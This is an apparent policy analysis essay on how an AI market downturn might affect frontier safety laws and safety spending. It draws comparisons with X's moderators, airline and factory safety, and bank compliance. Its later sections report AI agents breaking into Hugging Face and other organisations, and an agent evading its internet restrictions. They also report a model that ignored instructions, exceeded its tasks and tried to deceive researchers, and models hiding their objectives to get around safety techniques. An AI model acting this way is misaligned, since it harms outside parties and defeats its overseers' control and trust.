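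Google DeepMind has no comparable protection, because Alphabet is an ordinary company.

The White House accord of September 2026 creates no legal duty. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that broke these commitments in a downturn would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine.

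### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress could undo the American duties faster than the states could, because a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. SB 53 itself yields to any federal law that preempts it, but no such law existed at the start of December 2026.

Attempts to override state AI laws had mostly failed by July 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement claiming that federal rules already displace conflicting state ones, according to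 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration had more success discouraging new laws. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate that Republican Doug Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, was "unfixable", and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia has since won a state senate seat and plans to bring the bill back.

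In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

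The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

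Developers want different things from Congress. OpenAI has endorsed using the matching state laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, strongly criticised. He says it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents, which would cancel most of the three state laws. He also says the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin concedes that Anthropic had reason to fear giving more discretion to an administration hostile to it. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the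 part on state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in early December on what AI legislation should include, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

### The case that a downturn would loosen the law

Job losses would probably be the most persuasive argument for relaxing the law. Asad Ramzanali, a legal scholar at Vanderbilt, warns that an AI crash could spread well beyond the technology industry and cause mass bankruptcies and job losses (The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*). Legislators facing layoffs in their districts would be more willing to listen to employers who blame regulation. The technology industry could also show them an estimate from its trade group CCIA that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate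 rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption, which a slump in demand would make less plausible just when governments most wanted the money.

A downturn would also strengthen the argument for preemption based on competition with China. If American developers were cutting back while China's leading developers still had the support of large technology companies, supporters of preemption could argue that any legal duty puts American developers at a disadvantage. Matt Schruers, CCIA's head, already argues that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

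Both arguments would be weak because most of the duties cost little. They mostly concern documents, and the $500 million threshold spares small companies the heavier ones. Anthropic has about $70 billion of computing and other commitments due within a year, so repealing a duty to publish a framework would not noticeably help it. Audits and outside evaluations cost more, so a developer short of money would have a better reason to ask legislators to delay those.

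Congress is also unlikely to loosen the law soon. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and the new Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029. A federal law that simply cancelled the state duties would need many of their votes.

A state might weaken its own law under pressure from Washington, as Colorado did. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the Act before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, objected that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's law covered a wider range of AI uses than the frontier laws do, but its example suggests a state short of tax revenue might settle such a case.

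### The case that a downturn would tighten the law

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI development, argued the opposite in a 2025 post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*. He expects a crash to leave developers short of money and their executives distracted, which would make it harder for them to resist restrictions. He also expects journalists who had admired the companies to turn against them, and the public to be angry about the waste. Ellen thinks this would be a better moment to act than after a disaster, when many people might already have died.

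Readers who replied to the post doubted that the anger would be so broad. One expected a larger company to absorb a failing developer while people went on using AI as before, and thought only investors, who are used to losses, would be outraged. Another argued that developers can cut spending on training at short notice, so a slowdown would mostly hurt the cloud companies. That is less true now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A crash would hurt the developers more than it would have in 2025, which makes Ellen's scenario somewhat more likely.

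Even if Ellen is right, the new restrictions might do little for safety teams. The groups he hopes to bring together include artists, privacy campaigners, families of deepfake victims and environmentalists, who object to copied work, misuse of personal data and the effects of data centres. They could win strict laws on all of these without creating any jobs for evaluators or alignment researchers. Ellen also expects the public to ridicule talk of powerful AI after a crash, and he thinks AI safety advocates are badly placed to lead such a movement.

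The fear of ridicule predates his post. The journalist Kelsey Piper predicted in 2024 that if superintelligent systems did not arrive within a few years, many people would conclude that AI safety work had been unnecessary. She thought they would be wrong, because the case for caution depends on what such systems could do whenever they arrive, and a delay would give researchers more time.

Anton Leicht's *Bubble Politics* applies the same worry to a market crash. Most experts on frontier AI won policymakers' trust by being right that AI would advance faster than expected, and a crash would look like evidence that they were wrong. Leicht thinks that they and the politicians who had promoted AI investment would lose credibility. Policies against catastrophic risk would be especially vulnerable, because support for them depends on a belief in rapid progress, and populists of both parties would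 find it easier to dismiss expert warnings. He expects the leading developers to keep making progress through a crash, so the need for good policy would remain. He advises advocates to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when the conversation recovers.

Political support for frontier safety laws has grown since Leicht wrote in 2025. The Illinois bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also gave advocates a real incident to cite, when before they had mostly forecasts.

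More than half of voters in November's elections told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they voted on 3 November, before the worst week of the sell-off. The signs since then still point towards tighter law. Trahan proposed her stronger version during that week, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus the same month.

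The cause of a downturn would probably matter more than its depth. If AI companies ran out of money because models had stopped improving, Piper's and Leicht's predictions would probably come true, and legislators would see less reason for safety duties. If the money ran out because the industry had built too much or borrowed too heavily while its models kept improving, the warnings would still look sound. The evidence on model progress in December 2026 was mixed. Customers had received GPT-6.2 coolly, but AI systems were still gaining abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and mathematics.

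President Trump, who has rejected new restrictions on AI, could also veto a stronger federal law. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Federal law therefore looks unlikely to become much stronger or weaker before 2029, unless both parties agree on a bill such as Trahan's. The states can move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments in November, so more states could copy the existing laws. A downturn would probably threaten the Illinois audit requirement most, because legislators can more easily postpone a requirement that has not yet begun than repeal one that companies already meet.

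## Whether legal duties protect safety spending when money is short

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how companies treat their legal duties when money runs short, but older laws offer better evidence. X kept cutting moderators after an EU law required it to report how many it had. American airlines and factories have had to follow safety rules in both good and bad years. Large banks hired compliance staff after 2008 while laying off other employees.

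### X's moderators under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. According to the European Commission, these platforms must publish transparency reports at least every six months. Article 42, quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), requires them to state how many people moderate content for the EU in each official language, and their qualifications, training and support. The Act sets no minimum number of moderators. It calls for reasonable and proportionate means of reducing risks, so platforms judge, at least at first, how many people that takes.

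In its first report, in autumn 2023, X said it had 2,294 moderators worldwide. All of them worked in English, 81 spoke German and one spoke Dutch, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). YouTube reported 16,974 moderators and TikTok 6,125. A senior Commission official, quoted in The Star's *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023), hoped that "peer pressure" would make X hire more, but X reduced its team instead.

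| X's report | Moderators worldwide | Change since the first report | EU languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 2,294 | – | 11 |
| To March 2024, as first published | 1,849 | −19% | 7 |
| To March 2024, as revised on 31 May | 1,726 | −25% | 9 |
| April to September 2024 | 1,275 | −44% | 7, or 12 with second languages |
| July to December 2025 | 1,059 | −54% | – |

Social Media Today is the source for the latest count and for the 1,849 moderators X first reported, which X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) now replaces with the lower figure. A loss of users doesn't explain the decline, because X's monthly users in the EU fell by 2 percent, from 66.1 million in the winter of 2023–2024 to 64.8 million in late 2025, while its moderators fell by 39 percent. X made nearly all of these cuts after its mass layoffs of 2022 and early 2023, at a time when the Act already applied.

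A published measure can easily mislead, as X's figures on its moderators' languages did. After the May 2024 revision, nine EU languages had at least one moderator working mainly in them, but four of these had only one or two, and Dutch had none. X's next report also listed second languages. Counting those, X covered 12 EU languages, one more than in 2023, with 44 percent fewer people. Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian and Polish each depended on one person's second language. Researchers cited by The Media Leader found that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian.

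The Commission noticed the first cut within weeks, and on 8 May 2024 it asked X for details and internal documents, according to *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. NBC Philadelphia reported that X had until 17 May to answer. Two weeks after the deadline, X lowered its published count by 123. The Commission's questions may have prompted the correction, but they did not stop the decline.

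Penalties took much longer. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 that covered content moderation, among other subjects, according to Fortune (2023). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertisement archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned the number of moderators. Fabbri (2026) adds in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission generally keeps its evidence confidential, including its requests for information, so the public can't easily learn what X answered in May 2024.

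In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient because of its weak audit provisions, according to Irpinia24's *Trasparenza digitale, X si adegua alle regole UE* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, more than three years after the Commission opened the case.

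X argued in its defence that automated tools moderate better than people do. Zizola, speaking for the company, said it had also hired more staff for its threat disruption team, according to Euronews (2024). X's own figures give some support to its claim about automation. In the winter of 2023–2024, users appealed against 1.5 percent of automated decisions, and X reversed 17 percent of those it reviewed on appeal. For decisions made by people, the rates were 7.2 percent and 9 percent. That works out to reversals of about 0.26 percent of automated decisions and 0.67 percent of human ones. But most of the automated decisions were suspensions of spam accounts, whose owners have little reason to appeal. The figures also leave out harmful posts that X failed to remove, where a shortage of moderators would be most likely to show.

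X did become much slower at resolving requests for information from police and other authorities. The median was 74 hours up to March 2024. From April to September, the median for requests about illegal speech exceeded 500 hours, roughly three weeks, in 12 of the 14 countries that sent any. Requests of this kind had also risen, from 2,758 to about 4,830, and lawyers may do more of this work than moderators, so the delay can't be attributed to the staff cuts alone.

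X is also an awkward test because Musk dislikes moderation, and nobody can tell how many moderators it would have kept without the Act. Still, X more than halved its moderation team over two years while publishing the numbers the law required.

### Airlines and factories

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, all subject to the same federal safety rules. Because an accident can itself reduce profits, Rose compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the year before. After adjusting for the amount and kind of flying, she found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers. An extra five percentage points of margin went with about 5 percent fewer accidents.

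That effect is modest, and federal inspectors may be one reason it wasn't larger. Rose's study can't test this, because every airline in it had the same regulator. Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) complicates the result, finding that accidents and lesser incidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets and less likely at those far above or below. A plausible reason is that postponing some maintenance can help a manager reach a nearby target but won't make up a large shortfall.

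Cohn and Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), matched injury records from American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. Badly run companies might have both more debt and more injuries, so they also looked at changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. One came from a 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Another came from long-term debts that happened to fall due during the financial crisis. Injuries fell when companies received extra cash and rose when they lost it. Higher injury rates were also associated with substantially lower company value, so saving money on safety probably cost shareholders more than it saved.

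Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found a pattern like Madsen's in other industries. Companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates roughly 5 to 15 percent higher than companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The difference was smaller where more workers belonged to unions and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply with its injuries. These differences suggest that managers cut back less on safety when someone on site can object or when injuries quickly raise the company's costs.

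All of these workplaces had a legal duty to be safe, yet their safety varied with their finances. This is probably because the law leaves managers much discretion above the minimum, and an ordinary American factory can go decades without a federal inspection. The findings about profit targets give reason to worry about OpenAI, which has missed its revenue forecast and wants to list its shares in 2027. A company in that position has more to gain from a slightly smaller loss than one that has already given up on its targets.

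### Banks after 2008

Bank compliance is the best example of a safety function that grew while other jobs disappeared. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, shrank from about 260,000 employees at the end of 2011 to 241,000 at the end of 2014. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, told shareholders in 2014 that he expected the bank to have added about 13,000 people to regulatory, compliance and control work over those three years. If so, the rest of the bank lost about 32,000 jobs. Some of the 13,000 may have moved from other departments, but even then the bank was shifting people towards compliance while cutting jobs overall.

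Continuing supervision probably gave JPMorgan's managers more reason to hire than fines did. The bank agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 over mortgage securities, but a fine for past conduct is the same size whether or not the bank hires anyone afterwards. Regulators had also issued formal orders in January 2013 requiring the bank to repair its controls on money laundering and trading. Examiners who work in the largest banks all year round then decided whether it had done enough.

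Wells Fargo had an even stronger reason to spend on risk and control. In February 2018, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size of about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank lost business each quarter under the limit, and could get it lifted only by satisfying the regulator. By the time the limit ended in June 2025, the bank had added around 10,000 people in risk and control, while its total staff had fallen from about 259,000 to 217,000.

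Rules making executives personally responsible came too late to explain much of the growth. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular areas of a bank, began in March 2016. In a 2020 review by the British regulator, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have some incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work. Such a rule may help a compliance chief secure funding, but the large American banks had already done much of their compliance hiring without one.

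A natural experiment suggests that supervision limits risk-taking. In 1983 a federal regulator of savings banks moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the savings banks in that region then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere. But having examiners isn't enough if their agency doesn't act on what they find. Examiners at Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in September 2008, had recorded hundreds of serious deficiencies in the preceding years, and their agency rarely forced the bank to correct them. The agency was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid the most.

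The banks also had money. JPMorgan earned more than $17 billion in every year from 2011 to 2014, so its hiring shows that a mandate can protect spending from cost-cutting, but doesn't show that it can do so when a company is short of cash. Anthropic is in a comparable position because it has large reserves, and OpenAI would be too if it could keep raising money.

### What made a mandate hold

The clearest evidence that inspections reduce injuries comes from California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared each of 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with a similar workplace that was eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected companies were already improving for other reasons.

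No frontier AI law stations inspectors at a developer. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, which is more than the American states can do, but this is closer to occasional inspections than to the permanent examiners at a large bank. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the developer will choose and pay the auditors, much as Washington Mutual paid its regulator.

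To protect safety spending, a duty also has to set a measurable minimum. X's duty to report how many moderators it had was easy to check, but it set no minimum number. California's hospitals must have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so an inspector can find a breach by counting. The AI laws set comparable limits for paperwork, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. But developers choose how many tests to run and how difficult to make them, and the EU's Code of Practice calls only for "appropriate" resources.

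A minimum staffing rule would be hard to write for frontier safety because automation is weakening the link between headcount and testing, and a company might meet a quota with inexperienced people. A required minimum of test attempts per model, or of computing power for testing, would stay useful for longer, though it would still need regular revision as models improve.

Penalties can protect safety spending only if they come soon enough to affect the company. The Commission took two years to fine X, and a downturn could easily be over by then. If the Commission worked at the same pace under the AI Act, a developer that cut its evaluators in early 2027 could expect a fine in 2029, when it might have recovered, been sold or gone bankrupt. Managers who fear bankruptcy within a year have little reason to worry about a fine two years away.

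The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a company dismisses 50 evaluators who cost $1 million each per year, saving $100 million over two years. If it risked an EU fine of $2 billion, roughly the maximum for Anthropic at its recent revenue, the cut would save money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined were below 5 percent. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The cut would save money even if that fine were certain, unless the state could prove about a hundred violations.

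Publicity can sometimes have the same effect as a penalty. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that one press release about a serious safety violation improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as about 210 inspections. The Commission hoped peer pressure would work on X in a similar way, but it failed, possibly because the press releases named a company that had broken the law, while X only had fewer staff than its rivals. If so, publicly naming a developer for skipping promised tests would give a regulator more influence than publishing a table of safety team sizes.

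### How reports can outlast the work

A report takes about the same work to write however much testing it covers. In a team of ten evaluators, two might write the documents the law requires while eight run tests. If a downturn halved the team, the documents would still need two people, leaving three to run tests. The 50 percent cut in staff would reduce testing by more than 60 percent, and the company would still file everything on time. Language models make the documents less work to write, but they don't make the tests any better.

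A company that reads a legal duty as proportional to its own capacity can cite budget cuts as a reason to do less. In its August 2025 risk assessment, X (2025) described its measures as "proportional to X's capacity". The EU's Code for AI models leaves less room for this argument because it ties resources to the level of risk, not to what the company can afford.

A company can also keep a procedure but carry it out less thoroughly. People at X still reviewed applications for verified accounts, so the company could truthfully report human review. According to Fabbri, the Commission calculated that each review took 53 to 79 seconds on average, which is too short to confirm who someone is. A safety evaluation could become equally superficial if evaluators gave a model an hour instead of a week to attempt a cyberattack, yet it would appear under the same heading in a system card.

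Outside audits catch only some of this. The Digital Services Act requires one every year. X hired FTI Consulting for the first, according to its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), and BDO for the next (BDO, 2025). Across all platforms, the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent between the first year and the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent (KPMG, 2026). The platforms may have improved, or they may have learned what auditors want to see. Either could happen while platforms cut moderators, because the Act sets no minimum staffing level for auditors to check.

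Documents protect safety work only if someone can use them to find out what was done. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, found no meaningful link in X's report between the illegal hate speech that users reported and the amount X removed. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found platforms' risk assessments and audits so long and legalistic that their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people read them. A regulator could ask frontier AI developers for a few numbers in the same form each time, such as the attempts per test, the hours evaluators spent and the computing power they used. Those numbers would fall if a company did less testing, even if its reports got longer.

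## How far safety work is part of product quality

Even when the law doesn't require safety spending, managers may keep it on the argument that customers pay for models that follow instructions, stay within their assigned tasks and resist abuse, and that safety work gives models these properties. A company short of money would then protect its safety work, much as a carmaker keeps fitting good brakes in a recession.

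Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses fits this claim, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as the company's early focus on business customers, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits for the lead, or the popularity of its programming tool, Claude Code. A better test is to ask, for each kind of safety work, what a customer would miss if it stopped.

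### What a paying customer would miss

| Safety work | What a customer would notice if it stopped | How soon | Commercial motive to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | The model ignores requests or misreports its work | Days | Strong |
| Monitoring agents | An agent damages the customer's files or accounts | At the first serious incident | Strong for the customer's own systems, weak for other people's |
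| Blocking misuse | Fewer refused requests | At once, and often with relief | Mixed |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Nothing directly | After an accident or a government order | Weak |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | Nothing directly | Perhaps never | Weak |
| Research on future systems | Nothing | Perhaps never | Very weak, with one exception |

AI companies would keep training models to follow instructions in almost any downturn. But this is also ordinary product development, and many of the people who do it would not be counted as safety staff. The commercial motive is therefore strongest for the safety work that is least likely to be cut anyway.

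Monitoring matters more as companies sell agents, which work for long periods with access to a customer's files and accounts. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said that "model misbehavior" bears directly on whether AI developers can keep growing (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). A business would complain if an agent deleted its records, but it might not notice if the agent broke into a stranger's computer to finish a job.

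Customers want some protections against misuse and dislike the rest. They want agents that ignore malicious instructions hidden in an email, because they would be the victims. They gain much less from a filter that stops them or other customers from attacking someone else. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with guardrails that barred its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. A firm that wanted to test its own network would have seen them as a defect.

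Customers don't see dangerous-capability evaluations, but governments can make the results commercially important. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. A developer that can show officials what its models can and cannot do may be able to resume sales sooner, which is a reason to keep at least some evaluators.

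Interpretability could eventually give businesses the understandable models Amodei describes. For now, businesses mostly judge a model by its answers, so a company could stop this research for a year without losing sales. The same is true of research on future systems, and rivals can also use any results the company publishes. Alignment research on models that do AI research is an exception. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their own successors. Anthropic also warned that models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that relies on models to build their successors needs to know whether it can trust those models, so it has a commercial reason to fund this research even in a bad year.

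### A safeguard that customers resisted

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safety measure that tested its customers' tolerance. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and the model's answers immediately. For Mythos, Fable and later models of similar ability, Anthropic began keeping this material for 30 days on every platform (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). An attacker can split a cyberattack into requests that look harmless individually, and a record makes the pattern easier to find.

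Within a day The Verge reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy (CNA's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Microsoft is widely believed to be one of Anthropic's two largest customers, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic had written that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). In August OpenAI announced that it would let eligible customers use its most advanced models without keeping their data on its servers.

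Anthropic changed its approach in September and released an early version of a replacement on 23 November, four days after its shares began trading. Businesses must still keep the data for 30 days, but on their own cloud services and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. When it finds any, the customer gets the relevant transcript and decides what to do, and Anthropic gets only an alert.

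Instead of abandoning the safeguard, Anthropic spent months building a less intrusive version with more than 100 customers. Metz reports that the company expects the storage fees to be immaterial. The new version is weaker if the attacker is the customer, or an employee there with enough authority, because the person who receives the transcript may have planned the attack. Anthropic could afford the engineering, but a company short of money would have found it cheaper to drop the rule, and OpenAI's offer would have given it an excuse.

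### What the 2026 incidents cost

The agent incidents of 2026 look like the best evidence that poor safety is bad for business. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, also mention a report that an OpenAI model had breached the database of Australia's health system.

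Both companies delayed work as a result. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and moved engineers to security. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training them, with their internet access cut off (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

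OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October with a large improvement in working unaided. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model ignored instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Customers would notice these faults within days, so the decision is what the product-quality argument predicts.

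The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of that month was nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, a gap of about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned, so even if the missing model caused the whole gap, the delay cost no more than about $1.6 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-6.2's cool reception seems to explain much of the shortfall. OpenAI could easily cover that from its reserves, but a company with six months of cash would find the same delay much harder to absorb.

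Customers seem to have punished the developers very little. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion in mid-August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and close to $50 billion at the end of September. The two figures may not be counted in the same way, but there was no obvious loss of customers. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter in which it admitted its breaches. Mowshowitz considers that slow by Anthropic's standards. He lists as possible reasons a safeguard (the data-retention rule), several models that users disliked, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, but not the break-ins.

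The incidents had larger effects outside sales. By the end of September, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating, though the commission had reportedly started before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Sam Altman signalled that OpenAI would not list its shares while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the company postponed its listing to 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November and raised $81 billion. If safety was the main reason for OpenAI's postponement, the incidents hurt its access to capital far more than its sales. A company that needs investors soon would then have a good reason to prevent accidents that would embarrass it publicly, but that reason would not obviously extend to funding research into risks several years away.

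### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus makes only part of the product-quality argument, although a company selling shares has to explain how it will make money. Anthropic wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But it also said that returns on its safety investments are unclear, called the work "resource-intensive", and listed safety with computing power and talent as things that must share limited funds.

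Neither statement is strong evidence. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they also describe their virtues as profitable. It is more informative that the prospectus, according to Wang and Soni, does not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company has separately said that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. If research takes nearly three-quarters of all its computing, that is a little over 4 percent of the total. Investors who want to know whether Anthropic cut safety in a bad quarter would need the spending figure every quarter.

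Anthropic told investors that its caution could lose it money and that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In February it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of revenue, but Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

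Amodei listed some of Anthropic's costly choices in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's record on regulation. They include aggressively filtering biology requests, delaying Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. If they were expensive, product quality does not explain them, and Anthropic's leaders must have had other reasons, such as conviction. That is reassuring about Anthropic in good times, but in a downturn managers would find it harder to defend a safeguard that loses sales than one that wins them.

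Shareholders could support safety work or press against it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model, but that a high valuation would show that investors do not see safety as a hindrance. Anthropic's share price has been too volatile since its listing to show whether they do. Its founders control enough votes to ignore shareholder complaints for some time, and Anthropic warned that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests (The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*).

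### Harm to outsiders

The commercial motive for safety work is weakest when a model harms people other than the customer. If someone uses a model to help make a weapon, the victims have no contract with the developer. Bhaskar Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's long account of its risks focuses on investors and contains little about anyone else (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on the risks to the public.

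Lawsuits and insurance normally give a company a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders. An insurer that covered AI accidents would charge less to a developer with good tests, and the saving would help pay for the testers. But Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. Lawsuits can't make up the difference, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million. If a crash reduces the company's value to $10 billion, their expected loss falls to $10 million while the danger to everyone else stays the same. Spending $50 million a year to remove the risk would save the owners money before the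 crash but lose them money after it. Frontier AI laws do little to correct this, because their fines are also limited by what the company can pay.

### Models used inside the company

Models that a developer uses only internally have no paying customers. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Misaligned behaviour in this work could corrupt the research, weaken Anthropic's systems or affect the training of later models. The company also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment might decline.

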